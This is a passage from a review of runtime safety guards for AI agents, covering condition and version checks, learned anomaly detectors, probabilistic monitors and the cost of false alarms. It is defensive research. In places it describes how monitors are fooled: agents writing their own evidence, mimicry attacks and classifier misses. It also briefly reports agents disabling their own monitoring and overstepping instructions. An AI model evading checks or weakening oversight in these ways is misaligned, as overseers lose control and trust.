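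A state record can go out of date even in the very short gap between an agent's choice and its action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines this gap in browser agents that choose a button on a web page and then click it. If the page changes before the click, the click can do something the agent did not intend. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that researchers found such gaps in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

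One remedy is to merge the tool that checks a record with the tool that changes it, so that the agent doesn't reason between the two steps. *Mind the Gap* (2025) combines this with revised prompts and a monitor that looks for risky pairs of tool calls. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, the three measures together reduced the share of runs with a gap from 12% to 8%, according to the review. Most of the problem remains, which is a good reason to make the final check part of the write itself.

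Gaps also arise when several agents share a limit. If a team has £100 left and two agents each request a transfer of £60, a guard that checks both requests before either payment goes through will allow both. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) tested this with 256 operations competing for a budget that could cover 50. Guards that checked each transfer separately let about 80 through. MasuGate, which coordinates checks and payments drawing on the same budget, let exactly 50 through.

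Databases have long used version numbers to handle stale values. A record's version number increases whenever the record changes, and the database refuses a write if the number has changed since the read. This is safe for that record but can block a lot of harmless work. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, describe an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. While the refund waits for approval, someone might correct the customer's display name, lower the limit to £90 or lower it to £50. All three are *version conflicts*, because something the agent read has changed. Only the £50 limit is also a *decision conflict*, because it removes the justification for the refund. Their system, ATR, records the conditions that justify each action and rechecks those affected by a change.

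### Promoting a snapshot

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much these choices matter. Their test suite, ShiftGuard, covers 16 infrastructure operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Examples include restarting a job, deleting a stored file and granting someone a role. Just before the agent's write, another program makes a change that is either harmless or makes the write unsafe. The researchers compared three checks:

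- A *global check* blocks the write if a system-wide counter has changed since the agent's read.
- A *version check* blocks it if the version number of the record that the agent read has changed.
- A *condition check* blocks it if any of the action's safety conditions no longer holds.

One operation promotes a snapshot, which here means making a saved copy of a dataset the official one. When the record is at version 17, the agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet and that the policy allows promotion. The condition check requires all three facts to be true at the time of the write, and the data to be intact.

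| Change before the write | New version | Global check | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit counter increases | 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| A monitoring program writes a note elsewhere | 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

The proposed promotion is the same each time, and only the failed validation makes it unsafe. The condition check gives the right answer in all three cases because it tests the facts that determine whether promotion is safe. The check is also part of the database command that promotes the snapshot ("set promoted to true where validation is passed and promoted is false"), so the snapshot's record can't change between the check and the write.

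Zheng and colleagues ran 3,520 scripted decisions with each check. In 1,600 of them, the other program made a harmless change.

| Check | Blocked after a harmless change | Unsafe writes, all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% |
| Conditions checked in a separate step before the write | 0% | 45.5% |
| Global check | 100% | 0% |
| Version check | 80% | 0% |
| Condition check as part of the write | 0% | 0% |

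In one test, the researchers timed every change to fall between the check and the write, as an attacker who can choose the timing might. Checking the conditions in a separate step then worked no better than not checking. When changes arrived at random times, which is closer to ordinary traffic, the separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts.

The 80% and 100% figures also depend on the test design, since the researchers decided how many harmless changes would alter the version number. In a test with 16 programs making changes at random times, the version check's unnecessary blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. At 70%, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts under the condition check, 33.5% under the version check and 3.5% under the global check. A version check may therefore be adequate for a record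 that rarely changes, but it is a poor choice for one that changes often.

After a correct block, an agent can repeat the mistake if it is still using old data. In a separate experiment, agents retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. The share fell to 26.6% when they received current data, and to 1.6% when the guard also named the failed condition and its current value.

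### Conditions that nobody declared

The condition check's perfect score applies only to hazards that its conditions covered. Zheng and colleagues also tried five that they had left out:

| Hazard | Where the change appears | Global and version checks | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting a snapshot after someone has promoted a newer one | The same record | Block | Allow |
| Granting a role after the approval has expired | The same record | Block | Allow |
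| Replacing a credential while another replacement is under way | The same record | Block | Allow |
| Deleting a file that another job has started to use | Another table | Allow | Allow |
| Adding workers to a job after the quota has run out | Another table | Allow | Allow |

The condition check let each of these through in all 20 trials. The version check did better because it reacts to any change in the record, including changes nobody thought to write a rule for. Neither the version number nor the global counter covered the tables that recorded file use and quotas, so those checks also missed the last two hazards.

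Removing a required condition had a similar effect. On actions proposed by three language models, deleting the permission condition led to unsafe writes in 8.0% of decisions, deleting the condition on the resource's current status in 6.4%, and deleting the condition against repeating a finished action in 4.0%. Deleting the data-integrity condition alone had no effect because the condition against repetition caught the same cases. Deleting both let through unsafe writes that either would have stopped. An engineer who tests conditions by removing them one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the integrity condition is unnecessary.

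Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when ATR has no record that a condition depends on a certain fact. When they removed the only such link in 1%, 5% and 10% of cases, ATR allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe actions, so almost every missing link let an unsafe action through. When it is unclear which inputs mattered to an action, they suggest linking it to everything the agent received. If one of those inputs then changes and no rule can evaluate the change, ATR blocks the action or makes the agent plan again. This combines some of the version check's caution with the condition check's precision, but it can't help with a fact that nobody collected.

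A guard may also check a fact but fail to keep it from changing before the action happens. In another ATR test, an outside policy changed after the check, while the order stayed the same. Checking only the order's version let the refund through in all 100 runs, and also checking the policy's version stopped it in all 100. The runs repeated one scripted sequence, so they confirm the mechanism but don't estimate how often it matters. In ShiftGuard, a permission check in a separate system let through unsafe writes in 9.1% of scripted decisions, when someone withdrew permission between the check and the write.

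Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. For the file that another job has started to use, Zheng and colleagues added a condition that no job refers to the file. This worked when the other job had already finished recording its use. When the recording and the deletion overlapped, the guard's query missed the unfinished entry, and the deletion went through in all 100 trials. They then made both programs lock the file's record before proceeding. The deletion had to wait for the other job to finish, and the guard then found the new entry and blocked the deletion every time. Adding the lock to the new condition increased the median delay for a normal deletion only from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds, so the main difficulty is getting every program that can start using a file to follow the same locking rule.

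### Evidence that the agent cannot write

The version check depends on correctly identifying which version of a record the agent read. ShiftGuard tested taking the version number from the software that had served the record and from the agent's own proposal. Unsafe writes went through in 4.9% of decisions when the number came from the agent, and in none when it came from the software.

Suppose the agent reads version 17 of the record but writes 18 in its proposal. Meanwhile, the snapshot fails validation and the record moves to version 18. The numbers match, so the version check passes and the agent promotes a faulty snapshot. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong version number in 43.7% of its proposals, which led to unsafe writes in 14.7% of decisions. The Qwen and Gemma models almost always copied the number correctly, and their rate of unsafe writes was at most 1.1%.

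These were small models making copying errors, and stronger models would probably make fewer. But a hijacked agent could supply a false number on purpose, so better copying doesn't make its number trustworthy. The models' stated confidence doesn't help either. In the same study, it predicted whether an action was safe about as well as a coin toss, since a model can't account for a change it hasn't seen.

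The trust table for plants also applies to agents, with the agent as the PLC, its tool as the actuator and the guard's evidence as the sensor reading. If the evidence and the tool are trustworthy, a guard can catch a harmful call from a hijacked agent, just as a plant monitor can catch a bad command from an infected PLC. If the agent writes the evidence itself, only the tool is trustworthy, and the agent can make almost any call look justified to the guard.

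The agent must therefore not write the evidence that the monitor uses. The software that serves a record should store its version number, and customers should confirm a purchase on a screen that the agent doesn't control. Similarly, Kekatos and colleagues' repaired payee rule accepts a name only from the account system's own reply. The agent must also be unable to change the guard itself. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents in which agents had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

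A guard that queries the backend directly, as LeanGuard does, can still approve an action it should block if the agent can change the records the guard checks. Suppose a shop allows refunds only for delivered orders, and an agent has tools for updating an order's status and issuing refunds. The agent can mark an order as delivered and then request the refund. The guard's query would accurately return the status in the database, but that status came from the agent. To prevent this, the shop could let only the courier's system set the delivery status. If the agent sometimes has to correct it, the guard should treat the correction as a consequential action and require outside evidence, such as the courier's delivery record, before allowing it.

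## Learning what normal agent behaviour looks like

Every state check depends on someone writing down which facts matter. ShiftGuard's condition check, for example, let through all five hazards that nobody had declared. An alternative is to learn from recordings what an agent usually does and flag departures, or to use a learned model to predict an action's results. Residual tests do something similar for industrial plants, which behave regularly because of physical laws. Those laws don't make an agent's behaviour regular when it might edit code in the morning and book flights in the afternoon, so learning can work only if something else does.

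### Short sequences of system calls

Computer security researchers tried this on ordinary programs decades ago. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, learned the normal behaviour of Unix programs from their system calls. Their method slides a short window along a recording and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance. Suppose a normal run makes these eight calls:

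open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(The mmap call maps a file into memory, and getrlimit looks up a resource limit.) Looking three calls ahead gives this database:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
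| getrlimit | mmap | close | – |

A new run is identical except that its fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". Four of its pairs are missing from the database: "open" one place after "open", "getrlimit" two places after "open", "open" two places after "read", and "open" three places after "open". A run of L calls with a lookahead of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. Here L is 8 and k is 3, which gives 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

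Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages, designed to cover as many normal variations as possible, and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. The resulting database had only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The researchers expected many programs to be this consistent, because a program's code rarely changes and its system calls sit at fixed places in the code.

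With a window of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail had mismatch rates of 0.3% to 4.2%, while normal messages had no mismatches. But an accidental loop, in which two accounts kept forwarding mail to each other, had a rate of 1.8%, higher than some of the attacks. The rate measures how unusual a run is, so it can also be high for harmless runs.

Harmful runs can also look normal. The method ignores the arguments of each call, so it can't distinguish deleting a spare copy of a file from deleting the last one. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss intruders who used someone else's account. Wagner and Soto (2002) later showed that harmful programs can imitate normal sequences in "mimicry attacks", which Solko-Breslin and colleagues cite as a risk for agent guards too.

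### Estimating the chance of reaching an unsafe state

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, model states instead of calls. Their monitor works as follows:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for ten minutes". Each combination of answers is an abstract state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.
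2. Software records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows each other state. If the agent was in one state 184 times and went from there to another 31 times, the estimated probability of that move is 31/184, or about 17%.
3. While the agent works, the monitor finds its current state and calculates the probability that it will stay out of the unsafe states.
4. If this probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

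An invented example with three states shows the calculation. A draft has at least two copies, exactly one copy or none, and recordings of an agent that tidies folders give these probabilities for its next step:

| Copies now | Two or more next | One next | None next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let aₙ be the chance of losing the draft within n steps when there are two or more copies, and bₙ the chance when there is one:

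aₙ₊₁ = 0.9aₙ + 0.1bₙ

bₙ₊₁ = 0.5aₙ + 0.3bₙ + 0.2

Both a and b start at zero. They are 0 and 0.2 after one step, 0.02 and 0.26 after two, and 0.044 and 0.288 after three. The probability of keeping the draft for three steps is therefore 95.6% with two or more copies and 71.2% with one. A monitor with θ = 0.9 intervenes as soon as only one copy is left, while one with θ = 0.7 does nothing in either state. The calculation needs a limit on the number of steps, or a "task finished" state, because otherwise this chain is certain to lose the draft eventually.

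The copy-count rule does better here because it lets the agent work normally with one copy and blocks only the call that would delete that copy. Prediction is more useful when the last chance to prevent harm comes before any single action looks harmful, as when a car is getting too close to stop in time. Prediction can still miss variables, because an expert has to choose the conditions in step 1.

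Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated driving with Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or traffic violation, the monitor always raised an alarm beforehand. They also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms:

| Threshold θ | Warning time in the seven scenarios | Safe drives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
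| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning is no evidence that the monitor can predict events, because at that threshold it also flagged every safe drive. At the threshold with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the event.

The other test used a simulated household agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model:

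| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

With the strictest stopping rule, at least 87% of runs neither did harm nor finished the task. Warning the agent instead preserved most of the useful work, but about a third of the unsafe runs remained. The monitor looks up probabilities calculated in advance, which takes less than 50 milliseconds in the household test. The driving version takes about 100 milliseconds.

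The probabilities are rough, since Wang and colleagues recorded only 30 runs for each task or driving scenario. To guarantee with 95% confidence that an estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, they would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving and at least 530 for the household tasks. The guarantee also requires that the future depend only on the current abstract state. If the risk also depends on how the agent reached that state, the estimate can be wrong however many runs they record.

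### Written rules with uncertain facts

A written policy may depend on a fact that no database stores, such as whether a file contains personal data. A classifier can estimate the probability, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues use such estimates to calculate the total risk over a run. In their example, an agent redacts file a, combines the result with file b and sends it to an outside company. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1.

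If these three facts are independent, the redacted file is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The combined file is sensitive if either part is:

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the facts may be related. Redaction might fail only on sensitive files, which raises the first probability to 0.1. File b might be sensitive only when the redaction of file a succeeded, so the two risks never overlap. The highest possible risk is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more would block this one only if it used the second calculation.

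Assuming independence can cause much larger errors. A redaction tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so if one run has a failure rate of 0.1, two runs will probably have a rate well above the 0.01 that independence implies. Converting each probability to a yes or no is also unsafe. Suppose two messages have a 45% and a 25% chance of mentioning a secret project. A guard that counts only probabilities above 50% treats both as harmless, although the chance that at least one mentions the project could be as high as 70%.

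Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of facts, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster calculation that may overestimate the worst case but never underestimates it. If its result is below the company's limit, the true risk is too.

This guarantee assumes that the input probabilities are correct, that the rules describe each tool's effects accurately and that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often. The last assumption is doubtful when an attacker can write the text a classifier reads. A detector that misses 5% of ordinary personal data might miss nearly all personal data that someone has disguised.

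On recorded agent runs with a risk limit of 50%, the method blocked every run whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit and no others. Sampling that assumed independence caught only 70% of these runs on one of the two benchmarks. However, the researchers generated the input probabilities at random and used the same probabilities to calculate the correct answers. The test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether real leaks would match the estimates. Checks averaged 221 milliseconds on one benchmark and 303 on the other, but the researchers left out runs too complex for an exact calculation.

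Long runs are the main practical difficulty, because the bound can approach 100%. If an agent combines ten files, each sensitive with probability 0.1, the worst-case risk is 10 × 0.1 = 1, or 100%. If the files were independent, the risk would be about 65%. A guard with no information about how the files are related would have to block the transfer.

### Predicting what an action will change

Some guards use a learned *world model*, which predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model to predict short-term and long-term risks for agents that operate a computer. *DreamGuard* (2026) compresses the run so far into a numerical state, then estimates the immediate hazard of the next action and the risk that has built up. These methods could help where nobody can declare a tool's effects and the guard has no database to query.

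In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to look at a phone screenshot and a proposed tap, describe the screen that would follow, and judge whether the tap is safe. It correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. Guessing would score about 50% if the two answers were equally common, so even the human score is well below what a reliable state model would need.

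Judging risk was harder. Given 102 unsafe and 102 safe recordings, the model flagged 79.4% of the unsafe ones, and 66.4% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 41 of the safe recordings, a benign block rate of 40%.

Yu and colleagues then used SeerGuard to protect phone agents in 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. They report scores that combine safety with usefulness, and the underlying rates follow from those scores:

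| Agent's model | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the high-risk completions, but it also made the two stronger agents refuse about a quarter of harmless tasks. The combined score can rise despite these refusals if safety is weighted heavily. When safety counts for 80% of the score, GPT-5.1's score rises from 0.573 to 0.679, but with equal weights it falls from 0.703 to 0.668. Checking an action takes about 1.7 seconds.

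*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the predictions themselves cause the safety gains. It compares agents without predictions, agents that could request them, and agents whose every eligible action had to pass a prediction-based check. The table shows results for the agents without predictions and those with the compulsory check. The safety score, out of 100, measures how well the agent kept to the permitted tools, resources and data flows.

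| Agent's model | Digital tasks, safety score | Digital tasks, completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The compulsory check raised the safety score of all four models in the digital tasks, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. The check also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. Optional predictions were even less useful, and lowered the digital safety score of two models.

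High accuracy can hide missed risks. If five of 100 actions are dangerous, a model that always predicts "safe" is 95% accurate but misses all five. Zhao and colleagues found that some predictors with good accuracy missed many risky actions, and that several got much worse when they had to predict beyond the current action.

Zhao and colleagues also altered the predictions that the guard gave to Qwen. When they replaced each explanation with unrelated text, the safety score rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. They conclude that the agent doesn't depend on the content of the predictions, but this is only partly convincing, because the guard kept its original verdict on each action and could still block the risky ones. In another test, they also reversed the verdicts. The safety score reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7, which mostly shows that an agent can score well on safety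 by getting very little done.

The most informative test replaced the prediction with the real result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. Safety was 84.7 and completion 78.3, no better than with the ordinary predictions. Better single-step predictions would therefore probably not have helped this agent much. A guard also has to record the effects of earlier actions, as Sistla and colleagues' guard, Tether, does with its labels.

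### Computers whose activity keeps changing

Work on ordinary computers varies, so they can be used to test how variation affects a learned model of normal behaviour. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on data from customers of two commercial security services. The detectors build a *provenance graph*, which links programs to the files and network connections they use, and learn what the graph looks like in normal operation.

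For one test, the researchers chose a computer on which unfamiliar programs, file names and network addresses appeared every day. They trained the detectors on one day's activity and ran them for the following week, when no attack took place. Three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of the normal items, while Kairos flagged less than 12% and Orthrus less than 1%. But Orthrus raises few false alarms partly because it detects so little. In a real attack that used a cloud server to mine cryptocurrency, it flagged nine of 31,729 malicious items.

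Xiao and colleagues traced the false alarms to three causes:

- *Rare activity* was in the training data but seldom occurred. A Windows program that ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information set off many alarms of this kind.
- *New activity* was missing from the training data, as when a user downloaded a large number of images during an online meeting.
- *Changed details* were new file names, command arguments or network addresses in otherwise familiar work.

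A longer recording would help with some of this, but users keep doing new things. Using a model trained on another machine didn't work well either. The researchers measured how well a detector separates malicious from benign items across all possible thresholds. This measure fell by 27% on average when the training data came from a different computer, and by 38% when it came from a different operating system.

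Xiao and colleagues reduced one detector's false positive rate from about 25% to about 10% by grouping similar alarms and dismissing the frequent ones. This method could also dismiss a repetitive attack. In the mining attack, the same detector flagged 27,329 malicious items, which came from only 112 distinct programs, files and connections.

### Where an agent has a stable normal

A general-purpose agent is more like that changing computer than like sendmail. Sendmail's calls were predictable because its code was fixed, whereas an agent chooses its calls to suit the request. A coding agent that has never used a database tool will use one when someone asks it to fix a database. New behaviour often just results from a new task, and a detector that flags it will mostly interrupt useful work.

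Some agents have narrow jobs. An agent that processes invoices might always read an invoice, find the matching order, compare the amounts and schedule a payment. Its sequence of tool calls could be nearly as regular as a program's, as long as the model, instructions and tools stay the same. Wang and colleagues also relied on narrow tasks in ProbGuard's household tests, learning a separate model for each one.

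An operator can check whether an agent is regular enough by plotting the number of different patterns against the number of recorded runs, as Forrest and colleagues did for sendmail. If the curve flattens, the recordings probably cover most normal work. If it keeps rising at the same rate, no threshold will separate new tasks from attacks.

Recordings can become out of date even after the curve has flattened. Forrest and colleagues built a new database for each operating system and sendmail configuration they tried, and an operator would likewise have to make new recordings after upgrading the model or adding a tool. The operator can also turn regularities in the recordings into written rules. If the invoice agent has only paid suppliers listed in the accounts, the operator can require that for every payment. The rule would still apply after a model upgrade that changed the order of the agent's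 calls, and it would catch a payment to an unknown account even at the end of a normal sequence of calls.

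## What false alarms cost

Almost every call a guard checks is harmless, so even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, one of which is harmful. A guard that catches the harmful call and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 11 alarms a day, about ten of them false.

### When most alarms are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through this problem for computer intrusions. Let H mean that a call is harmful and A that the guard raises an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

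P(H | A) = P(H) × P(A | H) / [P(H) × P(A | H) + P(not H) × P(A | not H)]

For the company's agents, P(H) is 0.0001, the detection rate P(A | H) is 1 and the false-alarm rate P(A | not H) is 0.001:

P(H | A) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

Only 9% of the alarms are real. If the guard caught 70% of harmful calls, that share would fall to 6.5%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 50%. The false-alarm rate has the larger effect because it applies to 9,999 calls a day, while the detection rate applies only to the one harmful call. Ignoring how rare harmful calls are is known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

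Axelsson's example is a small office network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both intrusions and raised false alarms on only 0.001% of harmless events, a third of its alarms would still be false. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about them anymore. Kekatos and colleagues tested general approval rules that flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Even if one run in 100 were an attack, a similarly small share of those flags would be real.

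### From calls to interrupted tasks

An agent may need dozens of calls to finish a task, and any of them can set off a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags each harmless call with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n calls is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The table shows both calculations for the company with 10,000 calls a day, assuming the guard catches the one harmful call.

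| Harmless calls flagged | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real | 50-call tasks interrupted | 200-call tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.4% | 40 | 2.4% | 18% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 2% |

In practice, false alarms tend to come in groups. AEGIS's all came from one kind of database query, and ten routine events caused all 33 of SIMPLE's on the Sherlock power grid. Suppose the 10,000 calls make up 200 tasks of 50 calls each. At a 1% rate, 100 independent false alarms would interrupt about 79 tasks, but if each task affected had a group of ten, they would interrupt ten tasks, ten times each. An operator can't calculate the number of interrupted tasks from the rate per call alone, and has to count them directly.

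The person who answers the alarms needs to know the time between false alarms, a measure Urbina and colleagues proposed for plant detectors. Ten false alarms in an eight-hour day is one every 48 minutes. If the company doubles its number of agents, the false alarm rate stays at 0.1% of calls, but the time between false alarms falls to 24 minutes.

### How many alarms a person can handle

Process industries have standards for this. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the limits from ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, two versions of an international standard, and from EEMUA 191, an industry guide:

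| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an "alarm flood" | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

The average allows ten minutes per alarm because an operator has to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading start to recover before turning to the next alarm. A flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The limits apply to large plants with a central control room, and the Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them.

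These targets cover all alarms, real and false. The CUSUM detector that protected the SWaT tank gave one false alarm every 170 minutes. Seventeen such detectors on one console would average one every ten minutes, so false alarms alone would use up the whole target. The US water facility that Urbina and colleagues recorded had 106 PLCs.

Alarm rates were above the limits before explosions at two plants. HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that operators at an Australian gas plant received 300 to 400 alarms a day, or only two to three every ten minutes, and routinely ignored them before explosions there killed two people in 1998. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The flood of alarms hid what they needed to know, that liquid was building up in a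 vessel.

Ten false alarms a day from an agent guard is far below these limits, and one person could investigate them all. Axelsson doubted that a manageable number would be enough, because someone who finds nothing wrong nine times out of ten learns to expect nothing the next time. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, also says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm must be useful to the operator and have a defined response, with enough time to carry it out. A prompt like "The agent wants to run a command. Allow?" rarely meets that standard, since the reviewer may not know what the command would change.

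### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running most commands or editing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But many users also avoided the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

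Anthropic measured attention more directly in 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, though testers who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Even developers who were several times more careful would still miss many of these commands.

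The classifier is part of auto mode, which Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026. Fixed rules first let through tools that can't change anything and edits inside the project folder. A language model then judges the remaining calls in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured both on 10,000 real calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

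| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If a task sent 50 calls to the classifier and its errors were independent, the first stage alone would interrupt almost 99% of harmless tasks, and both stages together would interrupt 18%. Anthropic accepted more misses to get this improvement. The 17% miss rate is rough because it represents about nine of 52 actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

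These error rates depend heavily on the mix of calls. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that varied how much a task could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. It also blocked 19.8% of the acceptable actions, about 50 times Anthropic's figure for everyday work.

Anthropic later took a step towards a state check by giving its classifier the repository's current status before it judges commands such as "git reset --hard". That command permanently discards edits that the user hasn't saved to the project's history, so it does this damage only when such edits exist. Knowing the status could reduce both false alarms and misses, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Zheng and colleagues found a similar advantage on databases, where checking the relevant conditions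 avoided the unnecessary blocks that relying on version numbers caused.

### Choosing a response

The cost of a false alarm also depends on what the guard does next:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Risk when the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Block the call and end the run | The task fails, perhaps halfway through | Unfinished changes stay in place |
| Ask a person | The agent waits and the reviewer loses time | The reviewer approves out of habit or answers too late |
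| Explain, and let the agent retry | Usually one extra attempt | The agent finds a harmful version that the guard misses |
| Substitute a safe action | The user gets a slightly different result | The substitute is wrong for the situation |
| Run the call, then roll it back | The system loses good work | Some effects can't be reversed |

Asking a person works well for rare, serious decisions that can wait. While AEGIS waits for a reviewer, the agent makes no other calls. The wait lasts at most five minutes, so a question that comes up overnight will probably go unanswered.

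When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without working around the block. A false alarm therefore usually results in one retry. After three denials in a row or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user for input.

When an agent retries, misses accumulate just as false alarms do. If a classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and an agent makes three different attempts at the same harmful goal, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, assuming independent errors. Real attempts are probably related, which would lower the figure. A state check avoids this problem for the rules it covers. For example, if an order has already shipped, the check refuses every request to cancel it, regardless of wording.

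Replacing a flagged action with a safe one, as in McLaughlin's C2, requires engineers to have worked out the alternative in advance. Rolling an action back requires the system to keep the old state. Railway keeps deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, so it can allow deletions without judging each one. A recovery period like this can't undo a sent email or a payment to a thief.

### When stopping is dangerous

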